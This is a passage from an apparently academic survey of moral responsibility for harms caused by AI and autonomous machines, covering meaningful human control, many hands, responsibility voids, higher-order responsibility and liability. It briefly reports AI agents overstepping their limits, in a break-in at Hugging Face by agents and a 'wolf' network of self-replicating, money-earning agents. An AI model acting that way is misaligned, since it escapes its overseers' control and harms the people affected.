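| Tracing | Fails, because the engineers know about the flaw but think it is the operator's problem, and the operator accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the flaw | Passes, because the safety manager understands the robots and knows that she must answer for them |

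The operator in the first version is an obvious candidate for a moral crumple zone. The second version uses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of separate lanes for self-driving cars, which make a vehicle easier to control by removing situations it can't handle. The two philosophers also want better training and licensing, because a commander or driver who doesn't understand a machine's limits can't satisfy the tracing condition.

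A commander can have meaningful human control over a weapon and still use it wrongly. If she knows that it can't tell soldiers from civilians and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, the weapon is doing what she wants and she understands it. She is guilty because she meets both conditions for meaningful human control.

Even when the conditions aren't met, somebody may be to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military case much like the first version of the grocery robots. Programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this is arguably a responsibility gap. But programmers who know about a dangerous flaw should make sure the commanders know too. If they don't bother, they are to blame, even if they sincerely believe it is somebody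 else's job.

Himmelreich's account of control requires the outcome to depend on the commander's order, but doesn't require the machine to respond to moral reasons. Someone who lays a landmine on a path to school is responsible for the deaths it causes, even though the mine can't respond to the difference between a child and a soldier. Meaningful human control is therefore more useful as a standard for building machines than as a test of who is to blame when one causes harm.

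Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use tracking to look for other people responsible for Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe. The legal process concentrated on the safety driver because she could have stopped the car. But the car was on the road because Uber wanted to test unfinished technology in public and officials in Arizona wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Uber and the officials therefore bear some blame too, at least at first sight, and owe the family and the public an explanation. An explanation seems clearly due, but the fact that a machine served someone's aims isn't enough to blame that person, since every successful product serves someone's aims. The evidence that Uber hardly ever checked on its drivers is a better reason to blame the company.

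### How much control, and whose reasons

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* reports that meaningful human control is still a vague and contested concept in law. The philosophical definition is clearer, but it doesn't specify how responsive to reasons a system must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let this depend on the setting. A robot in a hospital, for example, should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop. This is sensible, but the definition doesn't tell an engineer whether responding to the relevant reasons 99% of the time is enough.

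Governments have a similar problem with military AI. The draft on autonomous weapons that they discussed at the United Nations in 2026 calls for human judgement and control appropriate to the context. Two governments could accept this wording and still disagree about whether a commander who launched a weapon six hours ago has enough control over it.

It is also unclear whose reasons a machine should track. A customer wants the grocery robot to hurry, a pedestrian wants it to wait, and the city wants it to obey the traffic rules. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a self-driving car should follow the traffic laws and sometimes unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Most people would agree, but this doesn't follow from the tracking condition, which refers only to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people. We have to decide what the robot ought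 to do at a crossing before we can say whether it is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who disagree about values may therefore disagree about whether a system meets the condition. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the current account and tries to resolve it so that designers can put the idea into practice.

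### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, who deny that there are responsibility gaps, think the search for someone to blame distracts us from the more practical problem of building autonomous machines whose risks are morally acceptable. If a machine falls short of this standard, there is a *control gap*.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, define a control gap as a mismatch between causal and moral control. An agent has causal control when it produces a result, and moral control when it can recognise moral reasons and act on them. A 40-kilogram grocery robot has causal control over when it rolls into the road. It can't recognise why a pedestrian's safety matters more than a punctual delivery, so it needs either to gain that ability or to behave as if it had it. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that people have a duty to close such gaps, at least until the remaining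 risk is acceptable. They suggest four ways: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. For grocery robots, a barrier and a speed limit look much more promising than moral agency.

An advantage of this approach is that it can be used before an accident happens. Even if the supermarket should expect two serious injuries a year, it has about a 14% chance of having none. If it had never tested the robots, the control gap would exist even in a year without injuries. A regulator could order the company to fix the gap without first proving that somebody was to blame.

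But the approach doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and it offers little to the people who get hurt anyway. Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 500,000 chance of serious injury per trip, and the robots meet this standard. There would be no control gap, but the robots would still seriously injure about two people a year.

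## Harm through many hands

Tracing works best when one earlier fault clearly led to the harm, but sometimes there are dozens of small faults. An engineer shortens a test, a manager reads only the summary of the results, a hospital assumes the supplier checked everything, and a patient dies. Investigators may know exactly what each person did and still find nobody whose fault seems serious enough to match the death.

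Dennis Thompson named this the *problem of many hands* in 1980, in an article about government officials. Da Silva warns against treating it as another name for the responsibility gap. Many small contributions can lead to a gap, but some of the best-known gap cases involve a committee of only three people.

### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that rely on computers. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her list to machine learning. All four barriers still apply to AI agents, though they take new forms:

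| Barrier | Nissenbaum's version | An example with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Several people contribute to an outcome, so it is hard to hold any of them responsible | One company trains the model, another builds the agent, and a third gives it access to customer records |
| Bugs | Developers shrug off errors as an unavoidable part of software | The developer says that all language models make things up sometimes |
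| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent | The company says that its agent "went rogue" |
| Ownership without liability | Software companies own their products but use terms of service to deny responsibility for them | The terms of service tell customers to check everything the agent does |

The excuse about bugs is somewhat better than it used to be, because nobody knows how to remove every error from a language model. But it excuses only the existence of errors, so a company that lets an agent delete records without keeping a backup can't blame the loss on the nature of language models. Similarly, terms of service may settle who pays, but clicking "I agree" doesn't make a customer blameworthy for a fault that the developer hid from her.

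### A unanimous vote

It can be hard to find anyone to blame even when the group is small and its records are complete. Suppose five city officials vote on whether to let an AI system dispatch ambulances, and three votes are enough to approve it. The test results are worrying, but all five vote yes. The system later sends an ambulance to the wrong address, and a man dies waiting for it.

Each official can say that if she had voted no, the result would have been four to one and the city would have used the system anyway. So if people are responsible only for harms they could have prevented, none of the five is responsible. If the vote had been three to two, any of the three who voted yes could have changed the result by switching. The officials would therefore have a better excuse because more of them supported a dangerous system, which is odd.

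Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe an earlier model that gives a less extreme answer. It gives each person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mostly to what other people did, that would have made that person's action decisive. In a three-to-two vote, N is 0 for everyone who voted yes, so each scores 1. In the unanimous vote, two colleagues would have to switch before an official's own vote became decisive, so each official scores 1/3.

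A score of 1/3 is more plausible than zero, but the model still reduces a person's responsibility because others acted too. An official who persuaded two doubtful colleagues to vote yes would cut her own score from 1 to 1/3, even though persuading them arguably makes her more blameworthy.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, suggest asking whether a person could have avoided *contributing* to the harm, instead of whether she could have prevented it. This requires a way to identify contributions when nobody's action was decisive. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two would have been enough, so the rescue didn't depend on any one of them. Each walker still helped to cause the rescue, because each belonged to a pair that could have lifted the trunk and needed both its members to do so.

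The same reasoning applies to the officials. Any three yes votes were enough to approve the system, and each official belonged to several groups of three that would have had too few votes without her.

In their other example, two snipers shoot the same victim. Neither could have saved him by holding fire, because the other would have shot him anyway. But each could have avoided being one of his killers, so both are responsible. Likewise, each official could have voted no. Braham and van Hees would hold all five responsible, as long as it was reasonable to expect them to vote no. This fits Kiener's argument that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

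This is a better account of the vote than the other two, because "it would have happened anyway" is a poor excuse for joining in. But contributing to a harm isn't the same as being at fault. If the test results had been excellent, the five officials would still have contributed to the man's death in the same way, but it would be hard to say what they did wrong.

### Responsibility voids

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees call an outcome a *responsibility void* if several people bring it about together but none of them is responsible for it. On their account, the unanimous vote is not a void, but other cases are. In one, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither place was a better guess, so neither friend is responsible for the failure to meet.

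Machines could fail to coordinate in more dangerous ways than missing a meeting. Two companies' delivery robots might block a fire exit because they keep moving to the same side to let each other pass. Each company's rule could be sensible by itself, so we would naturally ask whether somebody should have made the companies agree on one rule.

Committees that vote on each question separately, like the one that hired a terrible lecturer, can produce a more puzzling responsibility void. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes an employee-owned firm that will cut everyone's pay to fund safety measures if a majority of a three-member committee answers yes to each of three questions. Each member answers no to a different question, so every question passes two to one and the pay cut goes ahead, even though all three members oppose it. Pettit concludes that none of them can be held responsible.

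Braham and van Hees reply that any member could have blocked the pay cut by answering no to a question when she believed the answer was yes. If such tactical voting is acceptable, the members could have avoided contributing, so there is no void. If it isn't acceptable, the void comes from a moral rule against tactical voting, and Braham and van Hees call it a *normative void*. Duijf and Van De Putte investigate whether voids can still arise when people are allowed to vote untruthfully.

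An *epistemic void* arises when everyone has a false belief that they were justified in holding. For example, the five officials might have relied on a mistaken test report that they had good reason to trust. Braham and van Hees once argued that such voids are too unusual to worry about in committees, but they now admit that this argument is less convincing in other settings. The argument is not very reassuring for AI either, because a thorough and honestly conducted test can easily miss a fault in a system that nobody fully understands.

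They would accept *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome, to avoid voids. Suppose a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice work on voting theory, while Charlie is an econometrician. Those who voted for Alice are partly responsible for the department hiring a voting theorist, but not for it hiring a man. The reverse is true of those who voted for Charlie.

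Responsibility for what a machine does is normally split among several parties, and this is mostly harmless. If a grocery robot hurts a child near a school, the developer may be responsible for its poor vision system and the supermarket for its route. The main disadvantage is that the two can argue about which fault was worse.

### Responsibility for the gap

Suppose the five officials have a chair, who doesn't vote but chooses the voting rule. She could have required a unanimous vote, so that any official could have stopped the system by voting no. If all five had still voted yes, each would have been responsible even by the strict test, because each could have prevented the harm alone.

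The chair couldn't have guaranteed that the man would live, since the officials might have approved the system under either rule. But she could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible if the system killed someone, and by choosing majority rule she made a responsibility gap possible.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* calls this second-order responsibility. The definitions build on one another:

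- A person has *first-order* responsibility for a harm if she could have guaranteed that it would not happen, whatever anyone else did.
- A person has *second-order* responsibility if nobody has first-order responsibility for the harm, and she could have guaranteed that this situation would not arise.
- A person has *third-order* responsibility if nobody has either of the first two kinds, and she could have guaranteed that *this* would not happen, and so on.

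If a conference paper goes unreviewed, for example, the assigned reviewer is responsible. If the conference chair never assigned a reviewer, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023), which introduced higher-order gaps, concludes that when nobody in an organisation is responsible for a harm, it is often because managers didn't assign tasks in an accountable way. When no manager is responsible for that failure, it is often because the leadership never properly defined the managers' roles.

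*Higher-Order Responsibility* proves that, under certain conditions, at least one person is responsible for a harm at an order no higher than the number of people involved. The people must act one at a time, each only once, and know what those before them did. Some combination of actions must also exist that would have avoided the harm. A lower order is sometimes enough, and the paper's main technical result concerns how hard it is for a computer to check this for a given procedure. The problem moves up a standard scale of difficulty with each added order.

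We can test the guarantee on the five officials by removing the chair and having them vote aloud, one after another. All five say yes. Nobody has first-order or second-order responsibility, but the first three officials have third-order responsibility.

To see why, suppose the third official had voted no, making the vote two to one in favor. The fourth could then have approved the system, or voted no and left the decision to the fifth. If the fourth had approved it, he would have had second-order responsibility, because he could have made sure that the fifth would be clearly responsible for any approval. The third official could therefore have ensured that someone had responsibility of the first or second order. The first two could have done the same. The fourth and fifth officials voted after the matter was settled, so they have no responsibility of any order.

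All five officials saw the same test results and voted the same way, so it is strange that their seats determine which three are responsible and which two are not. If we bring back the chair, she has second-order responsibility and none of the officials has third-order responsibility, which exists only when nobody has the second-order kind. By this test, a chair who picked an ordinary voting rule is responsible for the death in a way that the people who approved a dangerous system are not.

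The theorem therefore guarantees that someone had a certain kind of control, but not that anyone was at fault. This makes it more useful for designing procedures than for assigning blame. *Higher-Order Responsibility* gives the example of "give way" signs, which tell drivers who should go first and so make clear who is responsible for a collision. A city could similarly require one named official to approve each AI system, so that no official could later say their signature made no difference.

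### An impossibility theorem

*The Accountability Horizon* reaches a gloomier conclusion about groups of people and AI agents. It treats responsibility for an outcome as a fixed amount to divide among the members of the group, and requires any legitimate division to meet four conditions:

1. *Attributability*: only members who affected the outcome get a share.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share is larger than the probability that she could have given to the outcome, based on what she did and knew.
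3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share is above some minimum size.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups with a feedback loop that contains at least one human and one AI agent. In one example, a diagnostic model passes its findings to a second model, which recommends a treatment to a doctor. The doctor's response then goes back to the diagnostic model. The theorem also assumes that each AI agent partly follows human wishes and partly acts on its own, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern.

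Each AI agent has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the agent does things its supervisor wouldn't approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy score in the loop.

Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by the first condition only they can have a share of the responsibility. To foresee such an outcome, a member has to predict what the AI agents will do, and the proof shows that nobody can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *a*. By the second condition, nobody's share can be above 1 − *a*. In a loop of three members, the shares therefore add up to at most 3(1 − *a*), which is 0.9 if *a* is 0.7. But the fourth condition requires a total of 1, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

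In general, no legitimate division exists if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the smallest feedback loop. For a loop of three, the limit is about 0.67. A group without a feedback loop has no limit. The hospital in the example scores 0.175, well below the limit, while an imaginary trading firm scores 0.621. Audits and oversight boards don't help a group above the limit unless they make its AI agents less autonomous.

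A critic should reject the foreseeability condition. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, and the stranger dies. Under the condition, his share of the responsibility can't be more than 1/6, because that is the highest probability he could have given this outcome. Nobody else did anything, yet the shares have to add up to 1, so the conditions contradict each other even without an AI. The low probability of death doesn't make the man only one-sixth to blame, because it was outrageous to take that risk with someone's life.

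The completeness condition is also doubtful. It requires somebody to be responsible for every outcome, which leaves no room for accidents. It also makes blame a fixed total, so that one person's share leaves less for everyone else. But if two people plan and commit a murder together, both can be fully to blame. Compensation is more like a fixed total, because the victim's family has lost a certain amount and several people may have to split the payment.

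Someone who accepts all four conditions should worry about more groups than the theorem covers. The division can give shares to AI agents as well as people. In the hospital loop, the doctor is the only human, and her share can't exceed 1 − 0.175, or 82.5%, so the two AI models would have to bear the rest. If AI models can't be morally responsible, as most philosophers in this debate assume, some of the responsibility is missing even at a hospital that is safe by the theorem's standard.

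### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer propose another way to put a number on responsibility when a person and a machine make decisions together. They ask how much of the person's decision we could *not* have predicted from the machine's output. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a simple choice between two options, the formula is:

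human share = (uncertainty about her decision once we know the machine's recommendation) ÷ (uncertainty about her decision beforehand)

Suppose an AI system recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half. A clerk makes the final decision, and she follows 90% of the recommendations of each kind. Before we know the recommendation, her decision is as uncertain as a coin toss, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know it, we can be 90% sure what she will do, and the remaining uncertainty is:

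−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Her share is therefore 0.47 ÷ 1, or 47%. If she followed 99% of the recommendations, her share would be about 8%, and if she followed all of them, it would be zero.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to people who supervise autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when the person has important functions and makes the final decision. They conclude that policies merely requiring a human in the loop are misleading.

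*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes two laboratory experiments that tested the measure. Participants sorted items into two categories with help from systems of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with the participants' actual contributions and with how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were bad at the task but had a very good system. They relied on it too little, and so took on more responsibility than they should have under the model.

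The measure concerns causal responsibility and would be a poor guide to blame. A clerk who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it has a share of zero, although she is neglecting her job. A clerk who spitefully does the opposite of whatever the machine recommends also has a share of zero, because we can predict her decisions perfectly.

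A low share is still a useful warning about the job. If a bank finds that its clerks have a share of 2%, it should ask whether they are really checking the loans or are only there to take the blame.

### Blaming the organisation

In 1987, a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly 200 people drowned. As Da Silva recounts, the official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault for a fitting penalty. Pettit uses the disaster to argue that a company can itself be responsible, beyond any responsibility its employees bear.

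Pettit and the philosopher Christian List argue that some groups are agents in their own right. The pay-cut committee helps to explain why. All its members opposed the pay cut, so the decision to make it can't simply be one they share. An organised group can also collect evidence, weigh its options and act on its conclusions. If these abilities are enough for control and knowledge, an organisation can meet both conditions for responsibility even when no individual does.

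Pettit adds the practical argument that if a group's members can escape responsibility and the group can't bear any, people have an incentive to organise their work so that nobody is to blame.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows the appeal of this view. The warnings in May and July reached different people, so perhaps no single person knew enough to recognise the danger. But the company had all the information, and it seems fair to blame the company for failing to put it together.

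The main objection is that this lets individuals escape responsibility. A company can't go to prison or feel ashamed, and shareholders may pay its fine while the managers keep their jobs. *Higher-Order Responsibility* warns of a "circle of blame". Suppose two factories each dump enough poison into a river to kill all the fish. They could have saved the fish only by acting together. If only the pair is responsible, each factory can point at the other. The opposite danger is that blame will spread from the company to employees who had nothing to do with the harm, such as its cleaners.

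These are good objections to blaming only the organisation. We can blame the city for a procedure that allowed a dangerous ambulance system into use, and also blame each official who saw the worrying test results and voted to approve it. If the city disciplines nobody because "the system failed", it is misusing the idea of group responsibility.

Organisations can have excuses too. If the city had tested the ambulance system thoroughly, kept human dispatchers ready to take over, and received no warning of the fault, the city would be as hard to blame as any of the officials.

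## Taking responsibility without being at fault

Sometimes a robot injures someone even though everyone involved took proper care, as when low sunlight on a wet shop window led a grocery robot to break an old man's hip. But if the supermarket's manager heard the news and simply went back to her emails, most of us would think worse of her.

Several philosophers have tried to explain this reaction by arguing that people can have duties after an accident, or can take some on, even if they were not at fault.

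### The lorry driver

Discussions usually start with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a sober, alert and well-trained lorry driver runs over a child who has dashed into the road. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze 2022) quotes Williams's remark that there is "something special about his relation to this happening", which doesn't disappear when we learn that it wasn't the driver's fault.

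Williams calls the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. The driver is sorry that *he* ran over the child, wishes he had done something differently, and wants to make things right. A witness on the pavement may be just as upset, but she did not cause the death. Agent-regret also differs from guilt, which involves the thought that one has done wrong. A driver who had been texting should feel guilty, but Williams's driver has nothing to feel guilty about, and his friends would rightly tell him so.

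A feeling doesn't prove that the driver owes anybody anything. But suppose he truthfully tells the parents that it was bad luck, then adds that he has deliveries to make. Kiener cites philosophers who find such a driver callous or appalling, and one who thinks we can blame him for his disregard. So he can wrong the parents after the accident even though he didn't wrong anyone by causing it.

The grocery robot has no driver. Dozens of people worked on it, and the engineer who wrote its vision software may learn about the broken hip from an email a year after she finished her part. It isn't obvious that any of them is in the lorry driver's position.

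### Moral entanglement

Goetze argues that many of them are in a similar position. The argument accepts that nobody is to blame and goes roughly like this:

1. We already expect people to take responsibility for some things they didn't do. If a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, they would have misunderstood what it is to be a parent.
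2. In such cases it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The child acted alone, but the parents did a lot to shape how the child behaves. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*.
3. Developers are entangled with their systems in the same way. Even if a system learns for itself, they chose its training data and its goals, and decided when its training was finished. The people who put it to use are entangled with it too, because they determine what situations it meets.
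4. Entanglement gives people reasons to take responsibility, which means taking on some of the duties that a person at fault would have had. If the tie is strong, these reasons amount to an obligation.

The developer and the supermarket should therefore apologise to the old man, explain what happened and help with the cost of his care. The engineers should also test the robots in front of wet glass. In Goetze's own example, a military drone mistakes a village for an enemy base and kills a girl with a walkie-talkie. The drone's engineers might have to change it, or give up their military contracts and campaign against such weapons.

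Taking responsibility in this way doesn't make the engineer blameworthy. The old man has no reason to resent her for his injury, and she has no reason to feel guilty about it. But if she refuses to help find out what happened, he can blame her for refusing. Goetze adds that entanglement also applies to good results. The owner of a dog that rescues a stranger can take some credit, and so can the developers of a machine that saves lives.

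The examples are well chosen, but unclear agency can't be the whole explanation. Goetze says that the lorry driver is entangled with his own past self because he can't be sure what he might have done differently. If a dashboard camera proved that no driver could have stopped in time, that uncertainty would be gone, but it would still be wrong for him to shrug and drive off.

It is also hard to say how strong a tie must be. For Goetze, this depends on how much the connection matters to the person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more than citizens do. By that measure, an engineer who lives for her work would owe the old man more than a colleague who wrote the same code but cares little about the job. We could go by their jobs instead, and Goetze says that computing professionals are best placed to foresee and correct harm. But Goetze criticises other proposals for relying on that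 fact alone, since being able to help doesn't show that someone is answerable for the harm.

### Signing a blank check

Goetze looks for duties that people already have, while Champagne and Tonkens think somebody could volunteer for responsibility before anything goes wrong. In their original proposal, a senior officer or politician accepts responsibility for whatever an army's robots do, as a condition of holding a prestigious job. They call this "blank check" responsibility, because the person accepts it without knowing what they will have to answer for.

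The officer may have no causal connection to a particular killing apart from this agreement. Champagne and Tonkens reply that people create connections by agreement all the time. For example, the word "chair" refers to chairs only because English speakers use it that way.

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the idea to all autonomous robots. They ask us to imagine a robot that kills several people, after which a mob decides to blame you, although you had nothing to do with it. In a second version, you switched the robot on, and you had won public support for doing so by promising to answer for anything terrible it did. The mob's anger is much easier to justify in the second version. They classify the possibilities by who starts the process and when:

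| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person volunteers | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people choose the person | Framing | Scapegoat |

They consider the blank check the fairest of the four because the person accepts it freely, before anyone knows the outcome. They also expect it to deter people from switching on dangerous robots.

Punishing people for every injury their robots cause might deter them from using good robots as well. The supermarket manager, for example, might go back to delivery vans even if vans injured more people. Drug regulators have a similar problem, since the public is more likely to blame them for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one.

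Champagne and Tonkens call the signer's choice a "moral gambit", a term they take from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who have a related proposal for autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard want everyone who knowingly designs, develops or uses such a weapon to accept responsibility for its unforeseen effects, in the hope that there won't be any bad ones. Each person must accept it voluntarily and with a good understanding of the risks. It can't simply come with the job, as it does for the senior officer.

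Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons not meant to kill or permanently injure anyone. A person who took it with a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and Taddeo and Blanchard argue that even soldiers accept only the risk that an enemy will kill them on purpose, not the risk of dying because someone lost a gamble.

The distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons is less sharp than it looks. A weapon counts as non-lethal because of its purpose, so one sent to destroy a truck believed to be empty is non-lethal even if a man is asleep inside. Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to make that risk as low as possible, but armies would still be gambling with lives. Soldiers already face stray shells and mistaken fire that nobody intends for them.

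### Whether a promise can make someone blameworthy

Kiener objects that signing a blank check can't make the officer blameworthy. If she did nothing wrong, blaming her is inappropriate, whatever she signed. If she did something wrong, we can blame her for that, and her signature makes no difference. He compares this to hatred, since a person doesn't become worthy of hatred by announcing that he is.

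Champagne and Tonkens answer that "consensually-accepted indirect fault" is enough, especially when there is no other kind. The robot would never have acted if the person hadn't vouched for it and switched it on, so she has some connection to the harm.

But people aren't at fault just because a harm wouldn't have happened without something they did. And if switching the robot on is what makes the person blameworthy, someone who switches it on without promising anything should be just as blameworthy. The promise would then make no difference, although the proposal depends on it.

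Suppose a woman organising a picnic checks the forecast, which is excellent, and tells her friends, "If it rains, blame me." If it then rains, her friends may tease her, but she hasn't done anything wrong. But if she had promised to buy everyone lunch in case of rain, she would owe them lunch.

Kiener builds his own proposal on this kind of promise. He thinks people have a *normative power* to take responsibility, meaning they can create a moral obligation simply by declaring that they accept it. The manager can make herself answerable for the old man's injury, even after it has happened, by telling him she takes responsibility. She then owes him an explanation and perhaps an apology, and must make sure he is all right. She becomes blameworthy only if she breaks her word.

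Kiener defends this power by comparing it to promising. If a friend promises to help you move house, you gain some control over him, because you can hold him to the promise or release him from it. Kiener argues that victims want similar control. The old man wants somebody to owe him an explanation, which he can demand or decline, and this treats him as more than a damaged object in an insurance claim. Only people involved in developing or using the machine can give him this. If a stranger from another city claimed responsibility for the robot, the old man might reasonably find it insulting.

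Kiener considers the objection that the declaration is unnecessary because the old man's need for an explanation already obliges the manager to provide one, and replies that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't create it. You aren't obliged to paint your neighbour's house, however much he would like you to be. That is true, but the comparison is poor because you didn't send out a robot that damaged his house. The declaration is more useful when many people could explain and the old man doesn't know whom to ask.

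### Too many people to answer

In later work, Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm, whether or not they volunteer, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because it doesn't require fault. The lorry driver is answerable because he ran over the child and, like every driver, had a duty to avoid hitting people. His answer can be short, such as "I did my best, but I failed".

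Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner to explain why a duty should matter after someone has done everything it required. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, the reason still applies, and you should do the next best thing, perhaps by taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver can no longer keep the child safe, so the next best thing is to face the parents, explain what happened, and assure them that he cared about their child's safety.

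With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear. It sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable for all of it. Adding testers, safety consultants and interface designers to the example wouldn't excuse anyone.

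Someone who rejects Kiener's view might start with Shoemaker, who thinks the lorry driver is *not* answerable because the accident doesn't reflect his judgement. This disagreement is partly about the word "answerable". Someone could accept Shoemaker's account of answerability and still think the driver owes the parents a conversation.

Kiener admits that it is impractical to question so many answerable people, and unfair to pick only a few. He suggests that taking responsibility helps here, because a volunteer gives the victim permission to come to her first. That seems right, although the problem may be smaller than he thinks. The old man doesn't need forty separate apologies, so the supermarket could collect everyone's answers in one report and send someone who understands it to talk to him.

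### What the volunteer risks and what the victim gets

Taking responsibility for explanations is a fairly small burden for a volunteer, but signing a blank check could send her to prison. Champagne and Tonkens defend letting her sign one on the grounds that she can refuse. But an officer who must sign to be promoted, and who can't predict what the robots will do, has little control over what happens to her. Kiener points out that giving her more freedom to refuse makes the arrangement fairer but also reduces the chance that anybody will sign.

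Companies could abuse the arrangement too. A developer might pay a junior employee an extra £5,000 a year to be the "responsible person" for its robots. The employee would be a moral crumple zone, and his bosses could point to his signed contract whenever someone asked about their own decisions.

Victims also can't be sure that anyone will honour a promise to take responsibility. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody, even though people had chosen the target. A military that excuses them may well excuse a general whose only connection to a killing is a promise to take responsibility for an autonomous weapon.

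If the general went to prison, the victims' relatives would have someone to be angry with, but not someone who deserved it. Sparrow thought we owe our enemies a person who is responsible for their deaths, and a volunteer probably wouldn't satisfy him. The people who built and used the weapon could at least offer a genuine explanation.

### Liability without fault

The law has long made people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. Under *strict liability*, a person is liable for harm even if she was careful. The law often applies it to dangerous activities, such as using explosives, and sometimes to damage by livestock and pets. If a city applied it to grocery robots, the old man could get compensation without proving that anyone was negligent.

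Strict liability is easiest to defend when the person who pays also profits from the risk. This fits a supermarket better than a commander, who doesn't personally profit from the weapons she uses. In criminal law, strict liability usually covers minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas convicting a careful commander of a war crime would mark her as guilty of a grave offence.

Under *vicarious liability*, one party pays for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee. If a clerk carelessly sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank has to pay even if it trained and supervised him well. This model seems to fit AI agents, except that it normally requires the employee to have done something wrong. If an agent makes the same mistake, a court has to decide whether software can be careless, or treat the mistake as if a clerk had made it. Strict liability avoids this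 question because it doesn't require anyone to have been careless.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a recent proposal based on medieval English animal law. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, who work together at Harvard, want to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anybody can be held accountable for them:

| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
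|---|---|---|
| Low risk | *Pomeranian*: a city's chatbot for business owners | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of developers copy and change |
| High risk | *Pit bull*: a program that decides which emergency patients to treat first | *Wolf*: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

In 2024, New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody had programmed it to say this. Under the proposal that people take responsibility without being at fault, the city would have to correct the mistakes and compensate anyone they harmed, much as a dog's owner pays for damage the dog does.

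The proposal is sensible for dogs but helps less with wolves, which have no owner to compensate the victim. It is also easy to misclassify a system. Farrar presents the break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, but everyone knew whose agents they were within days, which makes them look more like escaped pit bulls. If losing control of a pit bull were enough to make it a wolf, owners would escape liability exactly when their dogs were most dangerous.

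Existing law doesn't yet cover everyone who might have to pay. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential liability gaps for AI agents, especially for the companies that develop the models.

Legislators could close those gaps and still leave the moral one open. Goetze thinks that strict liability "simply solves the wrong problem", because it doesn't settle how we should judge the people who have to pay, or whether anyone should blame them. Victims may also want much that payment doesn't provide. Suppose the supermarket's insurer sends the old man £30,000 and a form letter. He can now afford a carer, and he has no further legal claim. But he doesn't know why the robot hit him or whether it will hit someone else tomorrow, and nobody has apologised.

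The manager could visit him with one of the engineers, tell him about the sunlight and the wet window, and explain what they have changed. A law could require the visit, but it couldn't make them sincere. He may still want somebody to blame, and neither the visit nor the money can give him that if everyone really was careful.

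## Whether the gap is real and whether it matters

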